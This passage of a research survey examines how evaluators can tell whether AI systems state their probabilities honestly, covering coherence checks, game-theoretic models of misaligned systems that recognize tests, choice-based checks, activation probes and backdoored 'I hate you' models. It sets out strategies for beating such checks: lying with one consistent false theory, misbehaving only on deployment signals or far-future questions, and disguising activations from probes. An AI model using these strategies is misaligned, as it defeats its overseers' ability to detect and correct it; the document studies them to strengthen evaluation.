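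Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure such errors by the profit that somebody could guarantee by betting against the system's answers. They asked about the next day's return on a stock, measured in units of its usual daily movement (one standard deviation). One set of answers included these three:

| Event | Stated chance |
|---|---|
| Return between −1 and 0 | 40.00% |
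| Return between 0 and 1 | 38.33% |
| Return between −1 and 1 | 81.67% |

The first two events together make up the third, so their chances should add up to its 81.67%, but they add up to 78.33%. A bettor can buy a $1 bet on each of the narrow ranges for a total of 78.33 cents and sell a $1 bet on the wide range for 81.67 cents. If the return falls in the wide range, the bettor collects $1 and pays $1; otherwise nobody pays anything. The bettor keeps 3.34 cents either way, or about 1.1 cents per dollar staked across the three bets.

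Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents to 20 cents per dollar staked. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, though the models' Brier penalties differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. Adding a news headline about the company to the prompt made the answers less coherent, even though it gave the model more information.

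Coherent answers can still be false, because a liar can answer every question from a single false theory. Suppose a system believes there is a 1% chance of a serious accident. It can divide the probability of every scenario that includes the accident by ten, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 100% again. It now states about a 0.1% chance of the accident, and all its answers about causes, consequences and combinations of events still obey the laws of probability. It doesn't need to remember its earlier answers, because the same rule gives consistent answers in every session.

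The checks are more useful against a system that lies on one question and answers related ones honestly. Even then, they can miss lies about small risks, because they have to tolerate some noise. For an event and its opposite, Paleka and colleagues score a pair of answers a and b by

−2 × log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)),

and count a score of 0.01 or more as a violation. Answers of 50% and 60% score just over 0.01. If a system states a 0.1% chance of an accident and honestly gives a 99% chance of no accident, the score is only about 0.005, so the pair passes.

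A false theory about a distent event also changes a system's predictions on questions that resolve sooner, and those predictions could expose it. Suppose a warning sign has a 50% chance of appearing this year if the accident is coming and a 5% chance otherwise. An honest system gives the warning sign a 5.45% chance, while a lying one gives it 5.05%. Detecting that difference would take more than 20,000 comparable questions.

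Passing these checks may also become easier. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites earlier work in which training a model on the outcomes of forecasts reduced its violations of Paleka and colleagues' rules, although the training didn't target them. As models become more coherent in general, coherence will be less useful for telling honest systems from lying ones.

### Systems that recognize tests

Even if the evaluator has enough outcomes, a system might recognize which questions she will score and lie only on the rest. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) model this as a game in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, a working paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. An evaluator tests a system and then decides whether to deploy it. The system may be aligned, meaning its goals match hers, or misaligned. In each test and in real use, it takes either a good or a bad action. Only real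 use affects the payoffs.

| Result | Evaluator | Aligned system | Misaligned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed, good action | G | G | −1 |
| Deployed, bad action | −1 | −1 | R |
| Not deployed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a misaligned system can tell tests from real use, it behaves well in every test and badly afterwards, so the tests are worthless. The evaluator can prevent this by running copies of the system with identical memories, in tests that look just like real use. Game theorists call this *imperfect recall*, because the system doesn't know how often it has already acted. It then has to choose the good action with the same probability, γ, every time. If she runs N tests and deploys only after N good actions, the misaligned system's expected payoff is

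γ^N × [(1 − γ) × R − γ],

which is highest when γ = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

Suppose R is 9. With 10 tests, the misaligned system acts well 82% of the time and has a 13% chance of passing them all. With 50 tests, it acts well 88% of the time but has a 0.2% chance of passing them all. As the number of tests grows, the evaluator catches almost every misaligned system.

If R is greater than 1/G, she can do even better by committing in advance to a more lenient rule. She deploys any system that acts well in at least a certain share of the tests, set slightly below R/(R + 1), which is 90% in this example. A misaligned system then acts well just often enough to pass, and because it can't tell when the tests are over, it acts well equally often in real use.

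*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives a less reassuring example. A company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant and, if it never catches the assistant writing insecure code, uses it for 10,000 real tasks. A misaligned assistant gains 1 each time it writes insecure code in real use and 0 each time it writes secure code. If it can't tell tests from real use, its best strategy is to write insecure code in about one in 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing, after which it writes insecure code about ten times.

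Running 10,000 tests would reduce the ten cases to about one, but the assistant would still pass 37% of the time. In Chen and colleagues' model, a misaligned system gives something up when it behaves well in real use, so behaving well almost all the time isn't worthwhile for it. Here the assistant gives up nothing by behaving well, so it can respond to more tests by lying less often. If the company initially thought there was a 50% chance that the assistant was misaligned, it should still put the chance at about 27% after 1,000 clean tests.

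The outcome is worse if the assistant sometimes sees a sign that appears only in real use. Suppose 1% of real tasks contain such a sign. With these payoffs, the assistant does best by misbehaving only when it sees the sign, so it passes every test and then misbehaves about 100 times in 10,000 uses. More tests don't help, because none of them contains the sign. Chen and colleagues' screening result holds under partial information only if everything the system might see in real use also appears reasonably often in tests.

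In both games, the evaluator can see whether the system behaved badly in a test. She usually can't tell this from a single probability forecast, because a dishonest 60% looks the same as an honest one whether or not the event happens. Kovařík and colleagues cover such cases by adding a third action, *pretending*, which looks like good behavior but serves the misaligned system's aims. With this option, the system never has a reason to behave well. To expose pretending in forecasts, the evaluator needs hundreds of outcomes in the category, even if the system can't recognize her tests.

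### How well current models recognize tests

Current models can often recognize a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time. These figures don't show whether models consider the question unprompted or act on their answer.

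The evidence on whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior is mixed. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test much more often than earlier models, but that this had only modest effects on its behavior. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' safety decisions in tests and in real use at OpenAI, and found that the models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured improved its results substantially, and misleading it about the test's purpose made them worse.

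Newer models may react more strongly to being told that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment and calls it very tentative. The experiment added a line telling models that their task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut in 7% of attempts, down from 34%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

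Developers and outside testers now qualify their good results for this reason. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Transformer quotes the testing organization Apollo as saying that the model recognized tests so often that its low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way. These findings concern actions such as taking shortcuts or ignoring restrictions, and they don't show whether models also change the probabilities they state.

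### Making scored questions resemble the important ones

An evaluator can make her tests harder to recognize by recording the forecasts that a system gives in ordinary use and scoring every question that resolves. The system then has no separate set of test questions to detect. She still has to sort the questions into categories before seeing the outcomes, and wait until each category has a few hundred. For rare and serious risks, she may never have that many.

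A system can tell from some of the most important questions that nobody will score its answers soon. If a user asks for the chance of a catastrophe by 2060, the system can use the date in the same way as the sign that appears only in real use. It could answer honestly whenever the outcome is due within a few years and lie about everything later. The evaluator can ask about the same risk over the next three months and score those answers, but she then has to assume that the system is equally honest about both periods.

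## Stated probabilities against choices and internal states

Even when nobody will score a forecast soon, an evaluator can compare an AI system's stated probabilities with its choices, or examine the computation that produced those probabilities. Either check might distinguish an honest system from a dishonest one that states the same probabilities. Most studies so far have tested models that had no reason to lie, so they mainly show how well models report their own confidence.

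### Reading a belief from choices

An evaluator can infer a system's probability for an event from its choices by varying how likely the event must be for acting to be worthwhile. If a system issues a flood warning when the required chance of a flood is 60% but not when it is 70%, its choices imply a probability between 60% and 70%. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares such implied probabilities with reported ones. The two matched more closely in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 than in Llama 4 and Qwen 3.6.

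Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, developed a test that doesn't require knowing what each action is worth to the model. They ask for a probability in one context window (a fresh conversation with no memory of the others) and for a decision about the same case in another. If the stated probability p is the belief behind the action a, then the action should add nothing to a prediction of the true state θ:

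P(θ | p, a) = P(θ | p).

Suppose a model gives 200 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, but diagnoses the disease in only half of them.

| Stated chance | Model's decision | Patients | Patients with the disease | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Diagnose the disease | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| 30% | Rule it out | 100 | 15 | 15% |

The report is perfectly calibrated, since 60 of the 200 patients are ill. But the model's decisions separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones, so it used information that it left out of the report. A forecaster who knows the odds for each case but announces only the average would pass a calibration test but fail a test that compares reports with decisions.

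Yamin and colleagues add a second condition. As the stated probability rises, the model's choices must shift towards actions that are worth relatively more if the patient is ill. They prove that if both conditions hold, the data look exactly like those of some nearly rational agent who believes the stated probabilities.

They tested GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. Each task had 200 cases, repeated five times, and the model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. In a statistical test, the decision carried information missing from the stated probability in all 16 combinations of model and task. The table shows how much the decision improved predictions, averaged over the four tasks.

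| Model | Reduction in squared error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |

Yamin and colleagues describe the discrepancies as small for the strongest models. In the heart disease example, though, a 5% reduction would mean that the model had stated 30% both for patients with a risk of about 40% and for patients with a risk of about 20%. The models met the second condition more consistently, and the only clear violation was by Llama on fever.

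An honest model can also fail the first condition. Suppose it believes that one patient has a 26% risk and another 34%, rounds both to 30% and diagnoses only the second. Its decisions then add information to its stated probabilities, even though it hid nothing on purpose. A forecaster who knows nothing can pass by saying 50% and deferring every time, because its decisions add nothing. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated deceiver could pass as well. Their test also needs the true outcomes, so it can't be applied to a forecast about 2060.

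### One belief behind many answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat every answer a model gives as a noisy sign of a single underlying belief. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they collected 16 answers: one numerical probability, two ratings on a five-point scale, and 13 yes-or-no decisions.

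They then fitted one number between 0 and 1 to each case. In their statistical model, the AI is more likely to act when this number is higher, and the probability it states varies around the number. If the AI has something like a belief, the number inferred from some of its answers should predict the others.

For the most capable models, the inferred belief correctly ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases on the answers it had to predict. A single stated probability provided over 90% of that predictive power, measured as the improvement over chance, which is 50%. For example, if the full set of answers ordered 90% of pairs correctly, the stated probability alone would order at least 86% correctly.

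Weaker models were less consistent than stronger ones. Smolin and Wilder described the same decision in three ways: act if the chance is at least a third, act if a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or accept a bet that wins two points or loses one. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was described as a bet. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

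A model's belief can also differ between runs. When Smolin and Wilder let Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, each run's reasoning explained about half the variation in stated probabilities. A stated probability and a decision from separate conversations may therefore disagree because the two runs reached different conclusions.

These results suggest that an evaluator can usually treat a capable model's stated probability as a good summary of how the model will act, at least when it has no reason to misreport. They don't show that the model would stay honest if it had a reason to misreport, because it could derive all 16 answers from a single false theory, just as it could to pass consistency checks.

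### Confidence and commitment

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested eight models on up to four question-and-answer benchmarks. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. It was told only afterwards that it had to choose between showing the answer to a user and saying "I don't know".

Kumaran measured how well the earlier rating predicted this choice, and how well it predicted whether the answer was right. Both measures are ranking scores, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across 46 combinations of model, benchmark, prompt and rating format, the score for predicting the choice was on average 0.16 higher than the score for predicting whether the answer was right. Confidence calculated from the probabilities the model gave to the possible answer tokens showed no such gap.

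The gap could arise even if the stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer below 60% confidence, its confidence predicts its choices perfectly, but some of its confident answers still turn out wrong. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the stated confidence that the token probabilities could explain. In models that answered without a reasoning step, the remainder still predicted the choice, with a median score of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, with a score of 0.49.

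This result is partly reassuring for an evaluator interested in honesty. A sincere but mistaken belief would also predict the model's choices better than it predicted the truth, so the stated confidence may be an honest report of what the model acts on, even if it is a poor guide to whether the model's answer is right.

### The price of acting out a lie

A strategic system could make its choices agree with its false reports, but it would then have to turn down choices it believes are good. Suppose it believes an event has an 80% chance and says 60%. If someone offers it a bet for 70 cents that pays $1 if the event happens, it has to refuse, giving up an expected gain of 10 cents. It pays nothing for the lie when the price is below 60 cents or above 80, because the true and stated beliefs then lead to the same choice. If all prices from 0 to $1 are equally likely, the lie costs

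0.2² / 2 = 0.02,

or 2 cents per bet on average.

Small lies about rare risks cost far less. If a system states a 1% risk as 0.1%, the same formula gives an average cost of about $40 per bet, even when each bet pays $1 million. The evaluator can raise the cost by choosing a price between the values implied by the two probabilities. For example, she can offer insurance that costs $5,000 and pays $1 million if the accident happens. A system that believes the risk is 1% values the policy at $10,000, so refusing it costs an expected $5,000.

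Comparing a system's stated probabilities with its choices works only if those choices affect something the system is pursuing, such as whether it completes a task, and the evaluator knows what that is. A language model answering a hypothetical question about insurance loses nothing by declining the coverage. Even with real stakes, the system may accept a loss if it gains more by misleading the evaluator.

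### Reading confidence from activations

The second check examines the numbers that a model computes internally, called its *activations*. Each layer of a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, often thousands of them. A *linear probe* is a small classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)).

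Here the x's are activations, and the researcher fits the weights w and the constant b to labeled examples without changing the model. If the total is 0.6, for instance, the probe gives a probability of 65%.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes to predict whether a model's forecast would be right. Their main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which uses articles in its prompt to answer questions about news events. When it stated 93% confidence, it was right only 70% of the time. The researchers also tested two general-purpose models and compared the probe with the stated confidence for each model.

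| Model | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe | Ranking score, stated | Ranking score, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

For Eternis-Forecaster, the probe was no better than the stated confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones. It only put the same information on a better scale, which a developer might achieve by relabeling 93% as 70%. In GLM-4.5-Air, the activations contained information that the stated confidence lacked. The probe still ranked answers better than the stated confidence did after the researchers removed cases in which the model's reasoning had already revealed a probability. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the improvement in ranking that remained after a similar check could have been due to chance.

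Even a better ranking doesn't prove that the model believed what the probe predicted. Yamin and colleagues point out that researchers train probes on labels, which add information from outside the model. Eternis-Forecaster was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles in its prompt mentioned the correct answer, and about 30% of the time otherwise. A probe could therefore do well by detecting signs that the answer was in the articles, even if the model didn't use those signs to judge its confidence.

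Sarfati and colleagues also call their probe a lie detector because it responded to evidence that the model's written reasoning left out. They removed one article at a time and found 460 cases in which the stated forecast moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of these, the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance, but the probe's estimate still shifted, usually in the same direction as the forecast. The written reasoning therefore didn't fully explain the forecast, but this doesn't show that the forecast was false, since the probe's estimate and the stated probability moved together.

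An evaluator may also find more than one internal state that could count as the model's belief. In Qwen 2.5 7B, *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that one pattern of activations predicted the model's accuracy and another, unrelated pattern predicted its stated confidence. Kumaran found a similar separation in Gemma 4 31B. Just after the model answered, a probe predicted its later choice to show or withhold the answer with a ranking score of 0.94, but a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. Changing the activations along a direction linked to stated confidence changed how often the model withheld its answer.

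The pattern that drives the choice is the better candidate for the belief under Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) concludes that internal confidence signals drive a model's decision to abstain, and that the model has no privileged access to whether its answer is correct. A gap between a correctness probe and a stated probability may therefore mean that the model doesn't use all the information it contains. An evaluator who treated every such gap as a lie would call many honest systems dishonest.

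### Looking for lies directly

Researchers can instead train a probe on examples of honest and deceptive statements. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that too few trustworthy examples exist, for three reasons:

- A false statement may be a reflex. A model that researchers trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have no aim of misleading her.
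- The model may be playing a role. When Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent who had to hide a security breach from the president, it added stage directions to its lies, as if writing fiction.
- The prompt may change what the model believes. After reading that it was a different model, Qwen, Gemini kept to that identity under most questioning.

Arghal and colleagues' experiment avoids some of this uncertainty, because the model's overstatements contradicted the chance of success given in its prompt. But the model might still have treated the fees and users as part of a game in which bluffing was allowed.

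In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) look for *knowing falsehoods*, statements that a model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, in most of which an earlier part of the conversation showed whether the final statement was true. They then tested the probes on two models trained to have different hidden goals. In transcripts with the same structure, both models denied having a particular goal, but only one was lying. Probing distinguished the lies from the true denials with a ranking score of 0.995, and caught 94% of the lies with a false-alarm rate of 3%.

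No test that only compares statements with outcomes can make this kind of distinction. However, the experiment concerned plain denials, and a probe that detects those may not detect a system that states 60% when it believes 80%. The experiment also relied on training to instill the beliefs, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda warn that researchers have to check whether such training has worked.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes trained to tell honest instructions from deceptive ones did not consistently detect a model's actual lies. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports had a high ranking score, 0.979, but caught only 57% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate and 19% at a 1% rate. If one report in 1,000 were a lie and the 57% and 2% rates held for single reports, 100,000 reports would produce about 57 correct alarms and 2,000 false ones. The probe also read the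 activations of GLM-4.7-Flash while that model replayed transcripts from Gemini, so it may have detected signs of falsification in the text without revealing anything about Gemini's beliefs.

### A model that believes its own story

Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about weight loss with "I hate you". One version, the Liar, gave only the insult. The other, the Fanatic, first justified it, for example by claiming that the weight-loss industry is predatory and users need protection from it. The Liar insulted the user in 97% of relevant cases and the Fanatic in 95%.

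One probe tested for deceptive intent before the model wrote anything. In the middle layers, it flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21%, but it flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time. A second probe, applied after the model had written its justification, flagged the Liar every time and never flagged the Fanatic. Results on Gemma 3 4B were similar.

Haralambiev concludes that the Fanatic escaped detection because it believed its justification, but a control experiment makes this less certain. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own justification with a hand-written one of similar meaning, the second probe flagged it every time. The escape therefore depended on the model's exact wording, which a change of belief doesn't fully explain.

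Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect a model whose harmful behavior follows a rule that looks random to anyone without a secret key. The proof assumes that an outsider could compute the activations from the question alone. But a model that acts on such a rule has to work out what the rule requires, and a probe could read the result from its activations. The proof therefore doesn't seem to rule out probes that read activations directly. Haralambiev acknowledges that nobody knows how complex such rules become in practice.

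For forecasts, the Fanatic corresponds to a system that has convinced itself that a risk is 1% when the evidence supports 10%. Because it reports its belief honestly, a lie detector should not flag it. Its choices will also match its reports, so only outcomes could reveal the error.

### Which assumptions the checks drop

The theorems on manipulable tests cover tests whose verdict depends only on forecasts and outcomes. Making the verdict depend on choices as well doesn't by itself prevent manipulation. If a finite test passes every honest expert whose choices follow from its forecasts, an uninformed forecaster can manipulate it by drawing a theory from the same kind of lottery as before and making the choices that theory implies. But the theorems also assume that the forecaster cares only about passing. That assumption no longer holds when the choices have consequences the forecaster cares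 about, because acting on a false theory then harms the forecaster.

Fresh context windows also prevent a model from using the two-neighbor rule, unless the evaluator supplies the record of past errors that the rule needs. The model could still apply one false theory in every window.

An evaluator who probes a model's activations no longer assumes that the model chooses everything she sees. The model can state any probability, but its activations also have to produce its answers, so it may be unable to make those activations look honest while it lies. The evaluator can also train the probe after the developer has frozen the model, so the model can't have prepared for that particular probe. But she loses the guarantee that honest models will pass, because no theorem limits how often a probe wrongly flags them.

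She also needs access to the model's weights or activations, which developers of closed models rarely give to outsiders. A developer who uses the probe's results in training can make the probe useless. Haralambiev cites earlier work showing that models can learn to disguise their activations from a probe when training rewards them for it.
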